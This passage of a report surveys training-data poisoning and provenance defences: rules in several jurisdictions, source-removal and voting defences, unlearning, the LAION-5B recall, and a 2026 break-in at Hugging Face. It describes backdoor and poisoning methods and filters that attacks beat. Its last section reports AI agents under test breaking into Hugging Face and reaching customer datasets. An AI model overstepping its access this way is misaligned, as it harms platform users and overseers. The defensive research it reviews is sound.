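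In one case study, the guide cites joint reporting on AI data security as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. This appears to refer to the May 2025 guidance, which describes practical attack methods and calls them viable threats but doesn't identify an actual incident.

### ETSI, the UK code and NIST

The European standards body ETSI has published minimum security requirements for AI as a formal standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). WiredGov, a news service for the British public sector, reports that the standard covers the whole life of an AI system and treats data poisoning as a high-risk threat. The Estonian edition, published by EVS under the same title (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. Companies can adopt the standard or write it into contracts, but following it doesn't automatically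 satisfy the AI Act.

ETSI built the standard partly on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary. Under the UK code, developers who train on public data should document where and when they got it, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their own records. Few other official texts give this reason for keeping provenance records.

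The US institute NIST publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning, and the allied supply-chain guide uses its codes to label each risk. The classification helps organisations compare reports of attacks but doesn't cover which sources a developer should approve. NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI is more practical, recommending that developers track the provenance of training data where it is known and analyse the data for signs of poisoning and tampering. Neither NIST text is binding in itself, but a customer can require a supplier to follow it.

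### The rules compared

| Text, as it stands in December 2026 | Who is bound | Unit judged | What to record | Who may see it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652, in effect since November 2025 | In practice, public AI services that need to register | Domain, supplier or dataset | Source checks, contracts, and the origin of each item | Assessors and regulators | A failed assessment, which could block registration |
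| EU public summary, required since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU | All the model's training data | Main datasets and largest crawled domains | Everyone | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice, published in 2025 | Companies that sign | Website, under the copyright chapter | A copyright policy | The company may publish a summary | Harder to show compliance with the AI Act |
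| California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026 | Developers offering generative AI to Californians | Dataset | A high-level summary | Everyone | No penalty of its own |
| Allied guidance of May 2025 and March 2026 | Nobody | Dataset, supplier or model | Provenance, hashes, signatures and an inventory | The organisation decides | None |
| ETSI standard, UK code and NIST guides | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | AI system and its data | Origin of training data, in the UK and NIST texts | The organisation or contract decides | Whatever the contract provides |

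A developer working in China, the EU and California could keep one set of records for all three. If it stores the address of every page, as GB/T 45652 requires, it can add up the pages from each domain for the EU list and summarise the datasets for California. It couldn't recover the page addresses from either public summary.

The Chinese data standards, the EU form and the Californian law don't require a hash of each item, so a developer who wants to detect tampering by insiders has to add hashes and signed logs.

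## How much protection have these controls been shown to give?

Regulators can require source records without knowing how many attacks they would stop. Measuring that requires attacking training processes with and without source information and comparing the results. Researchers have done this on a small scale, mostly with models far simpler than a modern assistant.

Reviews treat source controls as promising but unproven. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests collecting only from trusted sources and tracking each item's history, but notes that good data is scarce and that somebody has to make sure the sources are reliable. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) also recommends provenance checks, but calls poisoning of large training pipelines an open problem because developers can't easily verify every source. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data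 sourcing, although their programme did only limited work on finding poisoned data in a corpus.

### Removing one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, described what they believed was the first defence to use provenance to filter out poison before training. Their example is a network of sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The method has four steps:

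1. Group the untrusted data by source, such as a device or an account.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all but one.
3. Test both models on a small set of data known to be clean.
4. If the model without the group scores better, discard the group. Then repeat the test for the next one.

Testing items as a group makes the effect of poisoned data easier to see than testing them one at a time, and it needs fewer training runs.

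The team tried this on support vector machines, simple programs that learn a boundary between two classes. In one test, the attacker relabelled artificial data points and moved them towards the other class. The table shows average accuracy when each device supplied 50 points, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Checking single items | Removing whole sources | All poison removed |
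|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Removing whole sources helped a lot when the attacker controlled at least 20% of the devices. At 10% it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it sometimes discarded honest devices. The high score at 50% looks like noise, since each figure averages only 20 runs. The method also needs enough clean test data. In a similar experiment, it improved results only with at least 120 clean points and came close to perfect removal with 280.

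Source records are even more useful when nobody has a clean test set. In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues put half of each source's data into training and half into testing. Removing the poison from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test still treated the poisoned items as correct. Removing the same source from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. A developer can do this only if they know which source each test item came from. The team left fuller tests of this version to later work.

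These are early results on very small models, and the attacker was trying to reduce overall accuracy. A backdoored model performs normally on clean data, so comparing training runs with and without the hostile source would show no difference. The compromised devices also sent only poisoned data, whereas a hostile contributor to the gardening forum could hide poisoned posts among millions of honest ones. The method needs about one extra training run per source, so testing the Common Pile's 30 sources would take about 30 more pretraining runs.

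Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, avoided all-or-nothing decisions by giving each source a weight. Their method chooses the weights α that minimise

∑ α*ᵢd*ᵢ + λ√(∑ α*ᵢ*² / *m*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ measures how differently a model can perform on source *i* and on a small trusted dataset, *m*ᵢ is the number of items in the source, and λ is a setting. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second stops the method from relying on too few of them. Konstantinov and Lampert report better results than from training on everything or on the trusted data alone. But 250 poisoned posts among 10 million can change a source's average loss by at most 0.0025% of the maximum possible loss, so the forum would keep almost exactly the same weight.

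Mathematical results also support keeping sources separate. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, cite an older proof that an attacker who can alter a fixed share of a single dataset limits how accurate any learning method can be. If that share is 5%, no method can reliably get its error rate below 10%, however much data it has. They proved that this limit disappears if the data comes from several labelled sources and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. With enough data from each source, a suitable method can then get arbitrarily close to the best possible result. Merging the sources before training loses this advantage, even if the training method is designed to resist poisoned data.

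The proof assumes that all honest sources supply the same kind of data. That is reasonable for 20 hospitals recording the same test, but not for a gardening forum and a court archive. The proof also concerns average error, which a rare trigger hardly affects.

### How early an attacker has to start

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned items, but someone with automated posting tools can always add more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, used the date each item became available to look for a limit that an attacker couldn't overcome by posting faster. An attack's *earliness* is the time from its first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and its *duration* is the time from its first poisoned item to its last. If someone posts poisoned items from March to May and collection ends in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration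 is three, counting the first and last months.

One defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a majority vote across the latest 24 models. An attack that lasts five months can affect only five of them, even if it poisons every item in those months. If the vote is 18 to 6, changing five votes makes it 13 to 11, so the result stays the same.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months. The models assigned each headline to one of 41 sections, such as politics or travel. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote was guaranteed to withstand attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, because recent headlines were the most useful for classifying new ones and training on a single month's data was enough to classify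 54% correctly.

The team calculated the guarantees from vote counts and didn't test them with an attack. The models were also small. Each was a simple classifier on top of the same existing language model, which stayed fixed, so poison in that shared model could have affected all 24 votes.

The guarantees also fail if the attacker can forge dates. A website owner can put any publication date on a page, so a developer should use the date when its own crawler first saw the text, which a good custody record contains. This works poorly for a new crawl, where every page has the same first-seen date. An attacker who posts a little poison every month for two years could also affect every voter.

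### Voting across groups of sources

The same idea works without dates. Suppose a developer divides its sources into 50 groups, trains a separate model on each, and gives the answer that most of the models choose. If the vote is 34 to 16, an attacker who controls eight sources, each confined to one model, can change at most eight votes. The result is then 26 to 24, so the original answer still wins. With nine sources the attacker could force a tie. In general, an answer is safe against *r* hostile sources if

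(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2*r*.

The protection holds however many poisoned documents each source contains, and even if the attacker knows how the defence works, as long as the attacker stays within the limit. The Pravda network's 150 sites could reach every group, so the developer should put sites with the same owner in the same group. A poisoned article copied to sites in 20 groups can also affect 20 models.

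Levine and Feizi introduced this kind of voting in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), but they assigned each item to a group by its hash, not its source, so their guarantee is stated as a number of poisoned items. On one set of images, at least half of the test results were safe against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. If one forum's 250 poisoned posts were split this way among 50 groups, each model would receive about five. That could still be good protection, because if a backdoor needs about 250 documents in each model, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker would have to supply about 12,500.

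In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 sets of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each set. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant choose a different tool. Voting together, the fine-tuned models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

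Guarantees for ordinary text are much weaker, because a changed word can affect everything after it. With 20 models fine-tuned on human preferences, the best voting method guaranteed roughly the first eight tokens of an answer against one altered example, and roughly one token on average against nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the preference data using an existing attack that tries to insert a chosen name into answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded in 48.9% of answers from a single model and 5.7% from the group. Voting reduced the success rate for every model and name they tried. This is encouraging because 10% is far more poison than the guarantee covered. However, they didn't adapt the attack to exploit the voting. They also poisoned only the fine-tuning data, so they didn't test a backdoor in the shared base model, which could reach every voter.

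### Why voting is expensive for large models

Each model that votes is trained on only part of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the effect of this using 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. They made each model narrower as the number of models grew, to limit the amount of computation.

| Models voting | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Attack success with 32 poisoned images | Attack success with 384 |
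|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds | 54.2% | 97.6% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds | 22.5% | 97.3% |

Training became quicker, but accuracy fell by about two-thirds with 16 models. The backdoor's trigger was a black square in the middle of the picture. Voting weakened the backdoor when few images were poisoned, but 384 poisoned images, or 0.03% of the data, defeated all three systems.

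The developer of a language model would face a similar choice. Splitting 15 trillion tokens among 50 models leaves each with only 300 billion, or 2% of the text. If every model is full-sized, training all 50 takes about as much computing as training one on the whole corpus, but answering a question takes 50 times as much. The models' outputs must also be combined to choose each token before the models can start on the next. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool test, running 500 models one after another on a single graphics chip raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but would need many more chips.

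Voting is therefore more practical for fine-tuning, where each voter can be a small add-on to a shared model, and for narrow decisions such as approving a payment. The developer still needs another way to protect the shared model's pretraining data.

### Poison that a quality filter caught

Some poison is crude enough to catch without source information. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and reply, then used a trained model to design texts that would teach other models to answer the prompt with that reply, without containing the exchange itself. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned to do this when the texts made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens, and their scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

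The designed texts were nearly meaningless, with phrases such as "the authoritative East vs Adam". A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also catch them, but they give no perplexity figure for clean text, so it's hard to judge how well that would work. They also don't say how much clean text the classifier would reject.

Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the poison, so this wasn't a hard test for the filters. When Draganov and colleagues used fluent answers instead, even filters set up with knowledge of the attack failed.

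### Which controls have faced an adaptive attacker?

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to get round it. Defences often do well against older attacks but fail against new ones designed to beat them, so a test with an adaptive attacker is much stronger evidence of protection than a test with older attacks.

| Control | What researchers measured | Evidence against an adaptive attacker |
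|---|---|---|
| Allowlists | Accuracy of models trained on selected sources | Argument; the corpus teams ran no attacks |
| Denylists | Share of pages removed | Argument; an attacker can register a new domain |
| Hash checks | Harmless files rejected | Strong for later changes, because nobody has publicly broken SHA-256; none for poison already in the file |
| Custody logs | Extra training time | Argument, based on the strength of the hashes |
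| Removing whole sources | Accuracy under two existing attacks | None; the attackers did not adapt |
| Voting by item or month | Accuracy and size of the guarantee | Proof, if the attacker stays within the limit |
| Content filters | Poison that gets through | Phantom Transfer beat filters designed to stop it |
| Proof-of-training-data | Detection of four kinds of cheating | Some tests of disguised cheating; very small additions remain a gap |

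No experiment is needed to show that a hostile site can't directly poison the corpus if the developer refuses every page from it. What the attacker will do next is uncertain. Someone who knows the allowlist will look for the approved source that is easiest to write on. A list of 1,000 carefully edited sites and one forum with instant registration may therefore give little more protection than a list of 1,000 such forums. Neither the number of sites a list excludes nor the accuracy of models trained on selected sources measures protection against such an attacker.

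### An experiment to measure what an allowlist adds

A useful experiment would measure how much more an attacker has to spend when the developer uses an allowlist. It would give attackers a budget of money and working hours, rather than a fixed number of poisoned documents, and measure how many poisoned documents reach the corpus.

The researchers could start with one saved web crawl and make three corpora of equal size with the same content filters:

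- an open corpus that uses only a denylist
- a corpus from an allowlist that reviewers have drawn up in the usual way
- a corpus from randomly chosen domains, as many as the allowlist has

The random list would show whether the reviewers' judgment helps or whether any short list would work as well. A separate team would receive all three lists and try to poison each corpus as cheaply as possible. It could add comments to saved pages, replace pages on domains that are for sale, or edit a copy of Wikipedia, but it wouldn't poison live sites.

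Saved copies don't have moderators, so the researchers would need realistic removal rates. Wikipedia's edit histories provide these. For the gardening forum, they could ask the owner for permission to post harmless messages containing an invented plant name, record how long each one lasts, and then delete any that remain.

This part needs no model training and could be informative on its own. Suppose it costs $500 to get 250 poisoned documents into the open corpus, $600 with the random list and $50,000 with the reviewed list. The reviewers' choices would then have made the attack about 80 times as expensive as it was with the random list. If the attack also cost $600 with the reviewed list, the developer would know that the list needed stricter rules for sites where anyone can post.

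The researchers would then train models to see how the surviving documents affect them. They should test a simple backdoor, a harmful action by an agent and a false factual belief, since these seem to need very different amounts of poisoned data. Each model should go through ordinary post-training before the test. The researchers should also measure general ability, to compare the protection with the performance lost by using the shorter list.

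The experiment needs 27 models, because each of the three corpora has a clean version and versions at two attack budgets, and each version needs three training runs. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ calculations. On chips that each do 400 trillion calculations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour, that costs about $10,000 per model, or $275,000 for all 27, before staff and post-training. A government institute or a large AI company could afford this. Souly and colleagues trained more models, some of them larger.

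The result would apply to one list and one team of attackers, and a cleverer team might find a cheaper way to get past the list. The researchers should therefore publish the lists and the saved crawl, but not any working attack on a live site, so that other teams can try to do it for less money.

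## What can be done when a bad source is found after training?

A hostile source can get past an allowlist, and it may be discovered only after developers have trained on it. Suppose a researcher reports in December that ten accounts on the gardening forum have been posting poisoned messages since March, and several models have already been trained on the forum. How well the developer can respond depends on the records kept before the report arrived.

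| Step | What the developer does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops collecting from the forum and quarantines stored copies | The forum's list entry and storage locations |
| Find | Lists every corpus and model that used the posts | Custody logs, origins of merged copies, each model's ancestry |
| Estimate exposure | Counts the poisoned posts that reached training | Filter results and number of repeats |
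| Test | Looks for the planted behaviour | A restricted copy of the poisoned posts |
| Retrain, repair or withdraw | Replaces the model, fixes it or stops offering it | Earlier checkpoints and a clean version of the corpus |
| Notify | Warns customers and anyone who reused the data or model | Who received which version |

Suppose the ten accounts wrote 2,000 posts. If the filter results show that 300 reached training, the developer should take the possibility of a backdoor seriously, because Souly and colleagues needed 250 for a simple one. If only 12 got through, a backdoor is much less likely. Without filter results, the developer would have to assume that all 2,000 got through.

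General benchmarks are of little use for the testing step. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with their originals on three standard tests, and the scores differed by one percentage point on average. A developer who has kept the poisoned posts can look for a trigger in them and try it on the model. If there is no obvious trigger, the developer can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most, then looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the base model's.

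### The recall of LAION-5B

The best-documented recall of a training dataset involved illegal images rather than poisoned data. The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.8 billion image links and captions published by the non-profit LAION. In September 2023, another researcher told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that keywords in image descriptions suggested a public dataset might contain child sexual abuse material, according to Fortune (2023).

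*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material using cryptographic hashes, classifiers and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. The researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The study found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008 (404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*).

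LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION could search for matches without opening any link because it had calculated hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023. It did this in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues, to stop attackers from poisoning the dataset by substituting false images.

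LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford's partners had confirmed. It believes most of the other links no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, which is true only for exact copies of images that its partners already knew about. Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched only 1,714 entries, so at least 1,400 hashes matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain this, but some websites may have changed their images between its download and Thiel's.

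As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had suspicious keywords and scored very high on an automatic measure of unsafe content. People who still have the old dataset can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry missing from the new version. Most of the missing entries are harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal.

The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people sharing it, when no central body hosts the images. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard way to withdraw a dataset, that creators often give no reason for withdrawing one, and that researchers sometimes keep using withdrawn datasets in published papers. Cleaning one dataset also does not clean related datasets, which can contain the same material. *A Common Pool of Privacy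 Problems* (2025) reports that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from Common Crawl.

### Models trained on the old version

Removing links from LAION-5B did not change models already trained on it. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had disclosed using parts of the dataset. Thiel called for platforms to stop distributing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway said it was retiring models it no longer maintained. People who had already downloaded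 the model could keep using it.

Other models inherited the problem less visibly. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, a medical image model whose training used LAION-5B and which other developers could build on. The paper proposes better records of how models derive from one another. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become more cautious about disclosing their sources, which makes it harder to tell which newer image generators used LAION's data. Nobody has the list of affected models that a complete recall would need.

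### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Sometimes the model misbehaves first and the developer has to work out which data caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for programs that classify images or detect malware. Suppose a program mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. An investigator who has that picture, the model and all its training data can proceed as follows:

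1. Estimate how each training item affected the model, and split the items into two groups with different effects.
2. Adjust a copy of the model to behave roughly as if it had never seen one of the groups.
3. Show both models the stop sign. The group is innocent if

   ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*),

   where *x* is the picture, *y* is the wrong answer, *F* is the original model, *F*⁻ is the adjusted copy, and ℓ is the loss, which is lower when a model is more confident in that answer. The attack then works at least as well without the group.
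4. Set the innocent group aside and split the remaining items again, until no more can be ruled out.

In tests of six attacks, at least 98.4% of the items the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned items. It took about two and a half hours on 1.28 million photographs. Four attempts to evade it reduced these scores by less than 4%. But the main backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than an attacker would need for the backdoors in language models. The method also doesn't identify where the poisoned items came from. Shan and colleagues point out that the investigator needs provenance records to trace them to a vendor or a breached server.

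Work on language models mostly concerns fine-tuning data. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trace a code-writing model's malicious suggestions back to poisoned training files. One language model describes the unsafe logic in a suggestion, a search program finds similar training files, and a language model then judges whether each file does the same thing. In most tests, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. They report consistently high accuracy, even against two attacks designed to evade detection. The method relies on the bad output resembling the poisoned data, so it would probably fail on Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned answers look unrelated to the preference they teach.

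Gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model, can reveal less obvious connections. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) score training examples in *Follow the Gradient* by how closely their gradients match those of harmful answers. They simplified an existing method enough to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics chips.

One method for scoring training examples was tested on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Given one random insecure example and one random secure example, the method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (guessing would give 50%). The Qwen result is too weak to blame any single example, but source records could make it much more useful by letting an investigator compare average scores across vendors or accounts. If the scores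 are independent and follow a bell curve, the average for 100 insecure examples would exceed the average for 100 secure ones more than 99% of the time. Comparing whole websites would work less well, because a few poisoned posts barely change a large forum's average.

Tracing results are not strong enough to settle a dispute with a vendor. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) finds that the results depend on how the investigator defines the bad behaviour, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. Researchers also have to test tracing methods on examples they planted, because nobody knows which data in a real corpus caused the behaviour (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025).

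### Retraining and repair

The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the poisoned data, but the developer has to find nearly all of it, because a few hundred missed documents could be enough to create a simple backdoor.

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any poison would avoid almost none of the retraining if the poison was in the pretraining data, because developers shuffle that data. If 300 poisoned posts are scattered at random through a run, the first one appears on average after 1/301, or about 0.3%, of the training. If the bad data was added during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

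Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training items without retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter language model. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned items and up to 10% of the original training compute, but none consistently matched retraining.

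Results depended on the attack. When poison had lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 81.7%, further training on clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. This training usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, and in a direction that clean examples don't correct. Most of the methods also passed a standard test of whether a model remembers an item, even though they had failed, so an auditor should test for the planted behaviour itself.

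*DUP* (2025) identifies suspicious items from the model's internal activity, then trains a small add-on to remove what the model learned from them. It reports success across several language models and attacks, including adaptive ones. Souly and colleagues also had some success with training aimed at a known backdoor, but ordinary post-training did not reliably remove the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. Further training therefore seems most likely to work when the developer already knows the trigger and what it does. The data used to repair a model also needs checking, because *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that an attacker who poisons the items chosen for unlearning can leave a new backdoor in a model that appears clean.

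A developer that can't show a repair worked should withdraw the model wherever a backdoor could do serious harm. Developers should tell customers about the problem without waiting for the repair. The first notice can give the affected versions and their hashes, the dates, the suspected behaviour and what to use instead. A customer with a bill of materials can search it for those hashes and warn anyone who built on the model.

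### The break-in at Hugging Face

A platform that hosts datasets can become a bad source even if no publisher does anything wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

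Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company said it had "verified" that its published software was clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering", and it did not explain how it had checked. It was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data. By early August, the investigation had found that they had reached five customer datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and had not affected any others, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

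*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes between reading files, having permission to change them, and publishing a change. The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the company found no unauthorised change in the software it released. These statements don't suggest that anyone altered a public dataset.

Users who recorded a dataset's SHA-256 hash before 11 July can check a new download against it. This is safer than relying on the version identifier shown on the website, because an intruder with enough control might change that identifier but could not have changed the user's own record. A mismatch could also be an ordinary update, so the user should ask the publisher before assuming an attack.

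Someone who kept no hash can compare the files with an older copy, their own or another user's. They can also check the publisher's signature, if the publisher stored the signing key outside the platform. If nobody copied or signed the dataset before the break-in, users have only the publisher's original, if it still exists, and the platform's statement about whether the files were changed.

Hosting platforms could make tampering easier to detect by combining the hashes of all their public datasets into one Merkle root each day and sending that root to several outside organisations. After a break-in, the platform could show which files had changed since the last root and check each change against the updates made by the dataset's owner. To do this, it would have to keep the hashes behind each root.
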